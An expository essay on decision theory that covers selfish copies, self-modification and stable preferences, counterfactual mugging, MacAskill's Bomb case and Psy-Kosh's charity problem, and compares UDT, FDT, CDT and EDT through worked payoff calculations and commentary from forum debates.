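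A commenter on Dai's 2023 post proposed that the original should have priority, so that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy acts in the original's interests. In the notation above, a is 1 for the original and b is 0 for the copy. The proposal is reflectively consistent and may count as selfish in the everyday sense, as the commenter hoped. But the copy always ends up with nothing, even though it remembers the same life. If the original has the choice, it takes the unit, and if the copy has the choice, it gives 2 units to the original.

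The proposal also needs an original. If none is left, the commenter would ask whom the original would have named as its successor. Suppose the machine destroys the egoist and builds two copies. An egoist who thought it was equally likely to become either copy would name both, and so would want them to give.

### Wanting selfish successors

In the discussion under *SUDT*, a commenter asked how an AI that can modify itself could remain selfish, and Dai listed some reasons it might. It might value being selfish, or value the existence of selfish agents. It might worry that if agents like it prevented selfish successors from existing, it would not exist itself. Or its copies might manage to cooperate despite their conflicting preferences, so it would gain nothing by changing them.

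Cooperation is the most promising of these. Suppose the copies can transfer pleasure and make binding promises, and the other copy promises to return 1.5 of the 2 units. The chooser then gets 1.5 by giving instead of 1 by taking, and the other copy keeps 0.5 instead of getting nothing. Before copying, the egoist expects ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, the same as it would expect from copies that cared about each other, so it no longer has any reason to change. But the promise must be binding, because a selfish copy that has already received the 2 units would rather keep them all. The other copy must also have something to trade. In Dai's original case it has nothing to offer, so the reason to change remains.

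Another commenter suggested that a selfish agent might show its successors an unusual kind of generosity by leaving them free to follow their own selfish preferences. With the numbers above, the egoist gives up half a unit to do this. If the chooser could give 1,000 units instead of 2, the egoist would give up 499.5. To stay selfish in every such case, it would have to value its successors' freedom more than any amount of pleasure. The commenter admitted that it would take "a weird sort of utility function" to produce this, and also mentioned a simpler possibility, that the agent is too lazy to change.

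Someone else in the discussion doubted that an agent could coherently want copy A to care only about A and copy B to care only about B. The agent will want both copies to care about whatever it cares about in the world. It can want their preferences to differ only if it values that difference as an end in itself, and values it more than everything else at stake.

Such a wish is not contradictory, so "incoherent" is too strong. A parent may hope that each of two children will stand up for his own interests, usually because the parent thinks this will work out best for both, and would stop hoping for it if it plainly did harm. An egoist who wanted selfish copies for that kind of reason would make an exception for Dai's machine. An egoist who wanted them even then would have a preference about its successors' character, which goes well beyond a preference for its own pleasure. The commenter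 was therefore right about agents who care only about outcomes such as who feels how much pleasure.

### Which selfish preferences survive

Armstrong argues that many impersonal utility functions are stable when agents can modify themselves, but that most selfish and indexical ones are not. His example is a CDT agent that values all its own future versions but no other copies. Before it is duplicated, it wants each duplicate to value both equally, since both are its future versions. But if each duplicate inherits the agent's preferences, it values only its own future versions, and the two become rivals. The agent can avoid this by using UDT, by committing itself in advance, or by valuing all copies equally from the start.

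A similar conflict can arise between one person's earlier and later selves. Suppose someone gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t), which is called hyperbolic discounting. If they can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they value the options at 10 and 7.5 and take the 10. Ten days earlier, they would have valued the same rewards at about 0.91 and 1.25 and chosen the 15. With exponential discounting, each day's delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, so the person would make the same choice on every date. Armstrong therefore counts exponential discounting as stable and every other kind as unstable.

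Vanessa Kosoy also drew a comparison with hyperbolic discounting in her reply to Dai's 2023 post. The formal theory of agents she is developing allows agents that care only about their own observations, but when such an agent has several copies, they all value one another equally. People may not feel that way about their copies. Kosoy regards this as a failure of rationality like hyperbolic discounting, because "it is always sensible to precommit to care about your copies". She thinks rational agents would settle the disagreement by negotiating with themselves.

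Her argument is sound for an egoist who has not yet entered the machine. But "always" is too strong, because the chooser has already left the machine and would lose a unit by starting to care. Negotiation doesn't help either when only one side has a choice and the other has nothing to offer. If anyone was irrational here, it was the earlier egoist, who didn't bind itself while it still had a reason to.

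Stable preferences do not have to be sensible. Armstrong mentions an agent that regards itself as a new person at each moment and doesn't value any of the later ones. It would soon die of neglect, but because it doesn't care about its future, it would have no reason to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues prove a more general result about agents that keep their properties over time. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. For every policy that includes such actions, they define an "effective" policy that produces the same outward behaviour without modifying the agent. They assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on this behaviour, so nobody rewards or punishes the modification itself. Every self-modifying policy then has an equally good unmodified equivalent, so a UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify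 itself.

The copying case illustrates the proof. A UDT agent that values both copies equally gains nothing by rewiring itself so that its copies will give, because it can already choose the policy "give if I have the choice", which brings the same 2 units.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a UDT agent chooses its whole policy at once, so its earlier self never has to trust a decision its later self hasn't made yet. So they also prove results for UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time. These results need stronger assumptions, including one that rules out coordination failures like the one with the red and green buttons. One of the proofs requires the agent to know only the rule behind its other choices, not the choices themselves, but it allows each modification to change just one response.

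All these proofs assume that the agent keeps one utility function and one prior, so they do not cover the egoist, whose reason to change is that its later self will want something different. They do support the idea that an agent which fixes its preferences has no further reason to alter them, provided the assumptions hold. But an agent that permanently cares only about copy 1 satisfies the theorem just as well as one that cares about everybody. Requiring stability therefore counts against preferences that shift, but gives an agent no reason to prefer altruism to permanent favouritism.

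### Freeze, rewind or keep

Dai noted in *Where do selfish values come from?* that an AI would judge its decision theory by that same theory. An AI whose selfish concern narrows would therefore make its present values permanent, turning itself into an agent with a fixed description. People judge themselves by something less definite, which Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy", so they have more options.

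If the egoist freezes its values just before copying, they cover both copies, so the chooser will give. If the chooser instead freezes its values just after learning that it has the choice, they cover only itself, so it will take. A few minutes' difference in timing permanently decides whether the copies care about each other, because neither agent will later see a reason to revise the outcome.

A person might instead conclude that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and try to rewind to their earlier values. If the chooser rewound to the moment before it learned which copy it was, it would care about both copies. Dai pointed out that someone who rewinds to before the very first observation is no longer selfish at all, but this follows from his assumption, made "for concreteness", that the narrowing agent begins by caring about everyone. An agent that began by caring only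 about its family would rewind to caring only about its family. Anyone who wants to base altruism on ignorance of one's own identity needs a separate argument for starting with concern for everyone.

The remaining option is to keep the inconsistency. Dai thought people might justify this by saying they value having a decision theory that isn't too alien to them. The chooser then takes its unit without regret, but anyone about to enter the machine still has a reason to bind their future copies.

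Dai had not chosen between these options by March 2024, when he wrote that he was in essentially the same position as in 2011. He was commenting on Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), which defends evidential decision theorists who revise their beliefs when they learn about their place in the world. Dai argued that many agents will expect their later selves to act against their present preferences, and will remove their indexical values to prevent it. Most agents that ever exist may therefore descend from agents that did this. He thought it would be strange if indexical values were philosophically correct but almost nobody had them.

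DiGiovanni did not find it strange. The other agents lack such values because their predecessors bound them, and no predecessor had bound him. He agreed that binding one's future self can be worthwhile, but only from now on and based on what one already knows, which in Dai's terms is freezing.

Dai answered with an argument for rewinding to earlier beliefs. Suppose DiGiovanni resolves to become updateless once he has solved the relevant philosophical problems, and to do so from the beliefs he holds today. When that day comes, he may reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about updatelessness, and that it was only an accident that he didn't. Dai asked why DiGiovanni should not correct the accident by acting as if he had made the resolution at fifteen. DiGiovanni replied that there was nothing to correct. A hypothetical predecessor, choosing before it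 knew who it was, might see a mistake, but he did not share that predecessor's point of view.

DiGiovanni's reply is a convincing argument against rewinding. The egoist at the machine has an actual preference about what its copies will do, and freezing lets it act on that preference. People who rewind must obey a preference attributed to their younger self, who had never heard of the question and so never formed one. It is also unclear why fifteen should be the right age. Another commenter asked whether Dai would want his ten-year-old self to have the power to fix his values forever. The same objection applies to freezing, since a person who freezes at forty gives that power to their forty-year-old self.

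DiGiovanni also quoted the philosopher Brian Hedden, who defended "time-slice rationality" in 2015. Hedden holds that the stages of one person's life, like separate people, can predictably bring about a result that is bad for all of them without any of them being irrational. On his view, the egoist is rational to want its copies to give, the chooser is rational to take, and the lost unit of pleasure doesn't show that either is irrational. The egoist still has a reason to change itself before copying, but Hedden's view blocks the inference from "my earlier self would have bound me" to "I ought to give". Anyone who draws that inference has to explain why a later self should defer to an earlier one, and the explanation can't come from the numbers in Dai's case.

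Dai has become less sure of UDT. In 2023 he wrote that he did not know whether it was even on the right track. In a later comment he said he no longer fully endorsed it, though he still preferred it to every other specific theory he knew. He was even more strongly opposed to building it into AIs, because if UDT is reflectively consistent, those AIs would never decide to give it up.

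## Counterfactual mugging: paying for the benefit of a self that never existed

In Dai's copying case, the copy who would receive the 2 units exists, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a payment that benefits only a version of the agent in a world that never came about. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The predictor is honest and reliable, and the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails.

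Judged from before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays. An agent that updates is now certain of tails. It compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. An EDT agent refuses because, once it knows how the coin fell, paying is no longer evidence that it will get the prize. Yudkowsky argued that an agent should pay if the offer will be repeated, since this improves its chances in the next round, but a CDT agent would also pay for that reason. Nesov ruled out that reason by making the offer unique. He also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all quantum branches, so the agent can't take comfort in a real counterpart elsewhere who is $10,000 richer.

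A commenter offered a more everyday version. A company is selling tickets at $100 each for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left, one of them the winner. You aren't there, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Several people thought you should pay him. Others pointed out that you have a friendship to look after, and that Bob's giving you a prize was never made conditional on your willingness to repay him. Your $100 also covers Bob's loss, whereas in Nesov's case the money goes to the predictor, and the person for whose sake the agent pays never receives anything.

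### How much the other world has to count

Suppose the agent has learned that the coin fell tails, and it gives outcomes in the heads world a weight of k and outcomes in its own world a weight of 1. Suppose it also regards its decision as determining what the predictor would have predicted. Paying is then worth 10,000k − 100, so the agent pays when k is above 0.01.

An agent that updates has a k of 0, while a UDT agent has a k of h/(1 − h), where h is the probability that the coin lands heads. If the coin is fair, the UDT agent's k is 1. It pays as long as h is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

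Because the threshold is so low, paying reveals little about the agent. An agent that cares one-fiftieth as much about the heads world as about its own still pays. If the prize were $101 instead of $10,000, k would have to exceed 100/101, so only an almost completely updateless agent would pay.

Whether paying is the better policy also depends on the agent's prior. Another commenter imagined a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If the agent expects to meet the rival with probability p and Nesov's predictor otherwise, the expected value of paying is $4,950(1 − p) and that of refusing is $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. This is a poor reason to refuse in the original case, where the agent has no evidence that the rival exists. As someone replied, a third predictor who rewards payers is about as likely, so the two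 cancel out.

### A payment that nobody can return

The prisoner's dilemma between copies suggests a way for a selfish agent to pay. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 on either result, and one that always refuses gains nothing. A selfish agent that has seen tails can pay without caring about the heads world at all. It only has to recognise that its two possible selves reason alike, as the twins do, so the reasoning that makes it pay on tails would also have made it pay on heads, which earns it the $10,000.

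Nesov's case has no such exchange, because only the tails self makes a decision and the heads self just collects the money. Cooperating for selfish reasons therefore gets the tails self nothing, so any reason to pay has to come from k.

Whether a positive k amounts to altruism depends on who the heads self is. Before the toss there is one person with two possible futures. If she cares only about her own wealth, but in both worlds, her preferences are self-regarding and she still pays under UDT, like a gambler settling a lost bet. If she thinks of the heads self as somebody else, the same payment with the same k looks like a gift.

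In academic philosophy, Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013) defends a view similar to the gambler's. He argues that a rational agent follows the plan with the highest expected value at the beginning, rather than choosing the act with the highest expected value at the moment of choice. He presents this as useful for any goal, from an egoist's wealth to a utilitarian's global happiness. Anyone who accepts Hedden's time-slice rationality, as DiGiovanni does in *Against dynamic consistency*, can reply that the woman after the toss need not settle a bet on behalf of the woman before it.

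Caring about other people isn't enough to make an agent pay. Suppose the agent gives all its money to a hospital. Once it knows the coin fell tails, keeping the $100 does the most for the patients who exist. Fallenstein points out in the comments on *SUDT* that even a completely selfless agent chooses differently from a UDT agent if it updates first. An agent can care about other people without caring about other worlds, and vice versa.

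They can also conflict. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a predictor that might have explained how to build safe artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but now asks the agent to murder fifteen people. If the agent values that knowledge highly enough, and k is large enough, it will kill people in this world out of concern for people in the heads world. Another commenter answered that anyone who seems to face such an offer has more likely gone insane, which is sensible but leaves open what k should be.

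### Do FDT and CDT differ only in what they value?

Some participants in the debate think the two sides differ only in k, or something like it. On their view, an FDT agent values all its copies equally, a CDT agent values only the copy it finds itself to be, and the argument over which is more rational is mostly about words. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes a similar view of updatelessness in the interview with Robert Wiblin excerpted in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*. He thinks the disagreement is largely semantic, because different communities ask different questions and use words like "right" differently.

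Dai partly agrees, and in a comment on *SUDT* he linked the intuition against paying to ordinary human selfishness. But he says UDT's weights for copies must be fixed but can be unequal, and he does not think the question is just about words. He thinks it is hard to argue that UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly until someone works out whether selfishness is a mistake.

The opposing reply is that a decision theory does not by itself determine what an agent values. This is clearly true of the twins, who cooperate without caring about each other.

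In counterfactual mugging, the reply is true but incomplete, because to justify paying, the agent needs both a link between its decision and the prediction and a reason to care about the heads world.

| | Treats its decision as settling the prediction | Counts only what its decision causes |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the heads world no weight | refuses | refuses |
| Gives the heads world a weight above 0.01 | pays | refuses |

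A CDT agent that cared about its heads self as much as itself would still refuse to pay, because paying after tails causes nothing in a world where the coin fell heads. So changing a CDT agent's preferences about its copies does not turn it into an FDT agent. *On Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar concession. It recommends building CDT agents that care about others or are too proud to give in to blackmail, and notes that they would behave like FDT agents in several of the standard cases. But they would still take both of Drescher's transparent boxes.

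The claim that only preferences matter is more plausible if the predictor works by simulation, because the disagreement is then about concern for copies. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, the predictor runs a simulated copy of the agent and tells it that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" may be the simulation, in which case its answer causes the person outside to receive either $10,000 or nothing. Let s be the probability it gives to being simulated. If it cares about the money of whoever is outside, the expected value of paying is 10,000s − 100(1 − s), which is positive when s is above 1/101. A CDT agent can do the same calculation, so it pays too. An agent refuses if it cares only about the copy it happens to be, since a simulated copy will never spend the money.

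*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) quotes Christiano on a broader doubt of this kind. He is unsure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist, or whether we don't exist and someone in a real world is thinking about us. Anyone who takes the second possibility seriously has a reason to pay, even if they care only about real people.

### The Bomb case

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which the agent loses far more than $100. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. FDT recommends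 Left, even though the agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

The policy of taking Right always costs $100. Under the policy of taking Left, the agent pays nothing but dies if the predictor errs. If the agent values its life at L dollars, the policy of taking Left is better as long as L/10²⁴ is less than 100, or L is less than 10²⁶.

The same arithmetic gives the weight, k, that the agent must put on other worlds to take Left once it has seen the bomb. It takes Left when 100 × 10²⁴ × k is greater than roughly L, the value it places on its life. If L is $10 million, any k above about 10⁻¹⁹ is enough. Because nearly all the prior probability lies with the worlds where Left is empty, taking Right is justified only if the agent hardly cares about those worlds at all.

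MacAskill argues that FDT violates a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. The twin dilemma doesn't raise this problem, because each twin gains from the policy it follows. In the bomb case, the agent dies so that versions of itself in other worlds can save $100. Saying that a decision theory has no values of its own doesn't explain why the agent should want this. A defender of FDT also has to claim that the agent's utility function still covers those other worlds.

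Abram Demski defended FDT's answer in the comments on MacAskill's critique. He compared the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational. He argued that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it and judge them by the probabilities this implies. MacAskill had objected that choosing by one's prior would mean eating an avocado sandwich after learning that one prefers hummus. Demski answered that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like. This answers the sandwich objection, but the gambler comparison is weaker, because the gambler chose to bet, while the agent may never have heard of the predictor before reading the note.

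*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) recasts the case as extortion. A hacker encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that it will pay a $100 ransom. A company that never pays almost always escapes attack, but once in a trillion trillion cases it loses its data. That loss is a consequence of the policy, and the two sides evaluate it differently: "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". One commenter thought that both sides could be right, since a rational policy can include irrational decisions. This may well describe how the two sides use the word "rational", but it leaves open which box the agent should pick.

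Dai thought that one version of MacAskill's argument works, depending on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. An agent who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT allows it to take Right. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. A selfish agent then takes Right, because Left will kill it if it is real, and if it is the simulation, it will vanish whatever it picks.

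Dai found this answer intuitively correct. UDT can't reproduce the reasoning, because it excludes indexical preferences. He considered this a problem for applying UDT to people, who plausibly have such preferences, but less of one for AIs, since he saw no reason to build selfish ones. One possible objection is that the predictor might not need to run a simulation. A possible answer is that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent would itself be conscious.

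Another commenter observed that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but replied that the person had made no commitment and that, given her values, taking Right was rational unless someone could show that those values were wrong. The commenter then suggested that the person could, on seeing the bomb, become a UDT agent whose utility function counts only people who saw the bomb without having committed. Dai saw nothing inconsistent in this, but the person would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might want to think for a long time before making the change.

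### "Me" and "not me"

Fallenstein's *SUDT* describes a version of counterfactual mugging in which a coin has a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and a predictor lets the agent choose between H, which gives humanity a good future, and T, which destroys the world. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have brought about the good future if it predicted that the agent would choose T after heads, and destroyed the world if it predicted H. Choosing T gives a good future with prior probability 999/1000, so a UDT agent who cares about humanity in all worlds chooses T, even though this destroys its own world.

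The commenter divided good and bad outcomes into those in a world the agent knows it inhabits, +Me and −Me, and those in other worlds, +NotMe and −NotMe. With these utilities, UDT chooses H when

u(+Me) − u(−Me) > 999 × [u(+NotMe) − u(−NotMe)]

If the agent doesn't care about other worlds, the right-hand side is zero and it chooses H however biased the coin is. If it cares a little, it chooses H as long as its own world matters to it more than 999 times as much as other worlds do. So an agent can refuse the mugger without giving up UDT. The commenter leaned towards H but hesitated because hearing that a coin had landed heads, when that was very unlikely, might be a sign of being in a simulation, in which case T would be better for the world outside.

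The labels assume an awkward definition of "me". The agent also exists in the tails world, and its life there is the same up to the toss, so "me" must mean something like "the one who has heard that the coin fell heads". An agent could have cared only about that person all along, and its preferences would be stable, though very strange. More plausibly, it acquires the preference on hearing the result, and its preferences are then unstable in the same way as those of Dai's egoist.

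Fallenstein accepted that an agent with the commenter's utilities should choose H, but did not accept that updating always amounts to indifference. Suppose a predictor will create an agent only if it foresees that the agent will press a button. Pressing leads to an outcome with utility −5, and the agent assigns utility 0 to every world in which it never exists, so its policy is not to press. Adding 10 to the utility of every outcome in which the agent exists makes pressing worth 5, so its policy becomes to press. Adding a constant should not affect the choice, but here it does unless the agent also adjusts the utility of not existing, and updating does not determine that utility.

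In other cases the two approaches agree, and both give a bad answer. Suppose humanity has either flourished or died out, with equal probability, while a woman was asleep. A reliable predictor wakes her either way. It gives her a button if humanity flourished and it foresees that she will press, or if humanity died out and it foresees that she won't. Pressing only causes her great pain. If she updates on having the button, she concludes that humanity almost certainly survived if she presses, so she presses if she cares about humanity. She also presses if she cares only about worlds in which she gets the button. Under UDT she doesn't press, because her choice affects only whether she suffers.

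### Caring only about the rule

So far the UDT agent's utility function has described what it cares about. One can also regard the agent as a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they fit a rule and not by their results. On this reading the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there maximises a fixed function that its builder gave it. Calculating the function involves the heads world, but the agent need not care about anyone in it. It pays the $100 and is content because it has done the right thing.

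On this reading, nobody can really mug the agent, because it values only acting rightly and it acts rightly by paying. To mug it, the predictor would have to demand something the agent values for its own sake, like the stakes in Yudkowsky's true prisoner's dilemma. The builder has a different motive, since installing the rule before the toss is worth $4,950 if the builder will receive the winnings.

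This explains how an agent could pay without any feeling for its counterpart, but the same explanation applies to everything the agent does. On this reading, a UDT agent that pulls a child out of a river does so only because the act maximises the function. The reading therefore doesn't distinguish a UDT agent built to help children from one built to enrich itself, since both care only about acting rightly. To tell which of them is altruistic, one has to look at what each agent's function assigns value to.

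People may follow such a rule out of loyalty. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a hypothetical person who has resolved to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Facing the bomb, he weeps and reaches for Right, but takes Left because he can't betray his past self. The essay treats this loyalty as separate from decision theory, and leaves open whether anyone could be so loyal with their life at stake.

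The essay also uses counterfactual mugging against MacAskill's alternative, which is to apply CDT to characters and dispositions as well as to acts. MacAskill can say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma but a cooperative character is the right one to have, because other people respond to character. But once the coin has fallen tails, a disposition to pay has no further good effects, so CDT gives no reason to have it. Loyalty to the agent's past self, who did exist, still gives a reason to pay. Someone who pays for this reason may give the heads world no weight, so the payment doesn't show that their k is above 0.01.

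## Ten people deciding for one charity: when a shared aim changes the right choice

In counterfactual mugging, an agent pays for the sake of a world that its observations have ruled out. A problem named after the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh creates a similar conflict between planning and updating, but it involves only ten ordinary people and a coin.

All ten want to raise as much money as possible for the same charity. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the organiser picks nine of them at random to be deciders, and if it lands heads, only one. Everyone learns whether they are a decider, but not how many others are. Each decider then answers "yea" or "nay", and the organiser donates according to this table.

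| Answers | Tails (nine deciders) | Heads (one decider) |
|---|---|---|
| All say yea | $1,000 | $100 |
| All say nay | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | $0 | cannot happen |

Suppose the ten can agree on a plan before the toss. If every decider says yea, the charity's expected donation is ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $550. If every decider says nay, the charity gets $700 for certain, so they plan to say nay.

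One of them, Alice, then learns that she is a decider. Nine people in ten hear this after tails and one in ten after heads, so she now thinks the coin landed tails with probability

(½ × 0.9) / (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1) = 0.9

If the other deciders will answer as Alice does, yea is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, and nay is still worth $700. So Alice wants to abandon the plan, and every other decider has the same reason to.

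### Twenty games

Suppose the group plays twenty times and each possible case comes up once. There are ten tails games, each leaving out a different person, and ten heads games, each with a different sole decider. Always saying yea raises $11,000, while always saying nay raises $14,000.

Alice is a decider in nine of the tails games and one of the heads games. In those ten games yea raises $9,100 and nay raises $7,000, so her averages of $910 and $700 are correct. But the other nine people can make the same calculation about their own ten games. Nine people then count each tails game and only one counts each heads game, although the charity receives one donation per game however many people decide.

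Alice is not a decider in the other ten games, nine of which are heads. In those games yea raises only $1,900, against $7,000 for nay. A policy of saying yea therefore gains the charity $2,100 when Alice is a decider and loses it $5,100 when she isn't. She cares about the charity whether or not she is a decider, and if the others reason as she does, her reasoning determines the answer in both cases. A UDT agent counts all twenty games and says nay.

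The problem doesn't require the ten to be copies. Fallenstein's *SUDT* traces it to an earlier one by Yudkowsky, in which copies of one agent wake up in green or red rooms. Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with people drawing coloured marbles, to show that the puzzle didn't depend on copying. Being told "you are a decider" is ordinary evidence, like drawing a green marble, so a special theory of how copies should form beliefs would not remove the conflict.

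It is less obvious why ten different people's answers should be linked. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, and calls it self-confirming if their believing in it makes it true. If all ten believe that the deciders will answer alike, each compares only "all yea" with "all nay". They all prefer the same one, so the deciders do answer alike. If two of them believed they would give opposite answers, they would be wrong, because both would reason from that belief in the same way and reach the same answer.

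The link between the deciders' answers also explains why Alice is tempted to break the agreement. If she treats the others' answers as fixed at nay, as planned, switching to yea earns the charity $100 after heads and nothing after tails. That averages $10, so a CDT agent keeps to the plan. A TDT agent, who updates but treats the answers as linked, expects the other deciders to switch too and says yea. Without a plan, CDT agents could settle on either answer, since anyone who expects the others to say yea does best to say yea too.

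### Removing the link, then the shared aim

Suppose the organiser gives each decider a rock instead of asking them anything. An outsider who wants to help the charity opens one door at random, looks for a rock, and answers for everybody. If there is a rock, the coin landed tails with probability 0.9 and the outsider should say yea, which is worth $910. If there isn't, the outsider should say nay, which is worth $700. This plan is on average worth $805, and the outsider has no reason to abandon it after opening the door.

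The outsider has the same evidence and aim as Alice, but can act on either observation. When Alice is not a decider, she can't say nay, and the people who can answer have heard what she would have heard as a decider. A commenter on Beluga's *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* makes this point more generally. When an observation rules out a possible world, the agent's decision is usually no longer linked to decisions made in that world, because the agent would have observed something different there and could have acted differently. Psy-Kosh's problem is an exception because other people receive the observation in Alice's place.

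The conflict also disappears if the answers stay linked but the deciders keep the money. Suppose the organiser pays every decider in full the sum that would have gone to the charity, and each person cares only about their own winnings. Before the toss, a person expects

yea: ½ × 0.9 × 1,000 + ½ × 0.1 × 100 = $455

nay: ½ × 0.9 × 700 + ½ × 0.1 × 700 = $350

Once they learn that they are a decider, they expect $910 from yea and $700 from nay. Both figures have doubled, because people who aren't deciders get nothing and everyone had an even chance of being one, so yea is the better answer both before and after they learn this.

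This version changes the total payout as well as the recipients, since nine deciders who say yea now receive $9,000 between them. The organiser could keep the original total by dividing it equally among the deciders. Nay is then the better answer, but again it is better both before and after a person learns that they are a decider.

| Expected dollars, yea / nay | Before the toss | If told "decider" | If told "not a decider" |
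|---|---|---|---|
| The charity gets one sum | 550 / 700 | 910 / 700 | 190 / 700 |
| Each decider keeps a full sum | 455 / 350 | 910 / 700 | 0 / 0 |
| The deciders split one sum | 55 / 70 | 110 / 140 | 0 / 0 |

So a selfish person may prefer either answer, depending on the payoffs, but has no reason to change their answer on becoming a decider. They stop considering only cases in which they had nothing to gain or lose. Those cases still matter to someone who wants the charity to do well, and they favour nay by $510.

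Caring about a charity is not quite enough to produce the conflict. A vain donor might care how much the charity receives only when he was one of the people who decided. Before the toss he would value yea at 455 and nay at 350, just like the people who keep the money. Ten such donors would not share an aim even though they gave to the same charity, because each would ignore the donations the others made without him.

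### A million people

In one game, humanity's survival depends on a choice between H and T and on a coin with a 1/1000 chance of heads. Fallenstein extends this game to a million people in separate rooms. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks all of them to choose. If it lands tails, the predictor asks one of them, picked at random. Humanity survives only if the coin lands heads and everyone chooses H, or if it lands tails and the person asked chooses T.

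If everyone's policy is to choose H, humanity survives with probability 1/1000. If m of them would choose T, and m is at least 1, humanity can survive only after tails, and does so with probability

999/1000 × m/1,000,000

This is highest when all million would choose T, which gives a 999/1000 chance of survival. Even a policy on which only 1,002 of them would choose T does slightly better than one on which they would all choose H.

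For a person who has just been asked, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. Heads had a prior probability of 1/1000 but made it certain that they would be asked, while tails had a prior probability of 999/1000 but left only a one-in-a-million chance of being asked. If this person updates and expects the others to choose the same way, choosing H seems to give humanity a 99.9% chance of survival, yet a population that reasons this way nearly always destroys itself.

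Fallenstein calls this the "probably counterfactual mugging" because being asked makes tails very unlikely but still possible. Being asked does rule out the cases where the coin landed tails and somebody else was chosen, and nearly all the benefit of choosing T comes from those cases. Fallenstein argues that a person should still take them into account, because whoever was chosen would reason in exactly the same way.

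Someone who updates can reply that these cases are now known to be false. DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, sees no principled objection to considering both how likely each world now is and which other decisions are linked to one's own. He also accepts binding oneself in advance, so his view implies that Alice should say nay if the group has bound itself to that answer, and may say yea if it hasn't.

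DiGiovanni also argues that an agent's beliefs should not depend on whether it is altruistic. Psy-Kosh's problem supports him. The probability of tails is 0.9 for any decider, whoever gets the money, and Alice should use that figure if someone offers the deciders private bets on the coin. But UDT is consistent with this belief, and only rules out choosing the charity's policy by averaging over the cases in which she is a decider.

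A commenter on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* gives a further reason to say nay. People's choices of decision theory may be linked, so if one person ignores the excluded cases, like-minded people may ignore them too, in situations where everyone would rather they didn't. This is a good reason only if people expect more decisions of this kind.

The disagreement also shrinks quickly when several groups play. Suppose each group tosses its own coin for the same charity, and all the deciders reason alike. Alice has evidence only about her own group, where yea seems to gain $210. In every other group, yea still loses $150 on average. With two groups, if Alice updates, she says yea, for an expected net gain of $60. With three, she expects yea to lose $90, so she says nay, as a UDT agent would.

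### Counting a share of the responsibility

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that an agent could keep the updated probability and still reach the answer it would have planned. It would only have to count its own share of the responsibility for a joint decision. Alice would then take credit for one ninth of the donation after tails, when there are nine deciders, and for all of it after heads:

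yea: 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110

nay: 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140

Nay is better again, and the figures are one fifth of the original 550 and 700. The correction works because it cancels the update. If n people out of N are deciders in some world, a person who learns they are a decider multiplies that world's weight by n/N. Taking a 1/n share of the responsibility multiplies it by 1/n. The combined factor is 1/N for every world, so the worlds keep the relative weights they had before the toss.

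A commenter on *SUDT* raised the same objection about a version in which the million people are copies of one agent, and put each copy's share at 1/1000. With that share, the weights would still favour heads, by 1,000 to 999. But a million copies choose together after heads, so each copy's share should be one in a million. The weights then favour tails by 999 to 1, as they did before the toss, and the copies choose T.

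Alice's answer therefore doesn't show what she believes about the coin. She would say nay if she kept the probability of tails at one half and took full responsibility for the decision, and also if she raised the probability to 0.9 and took a share of the responsibility. Armstrong notes that how much responsibility an agent takes for a joint decision affects what it does, which is one reason he works from decisions instead of trying to settle the probabilities first.

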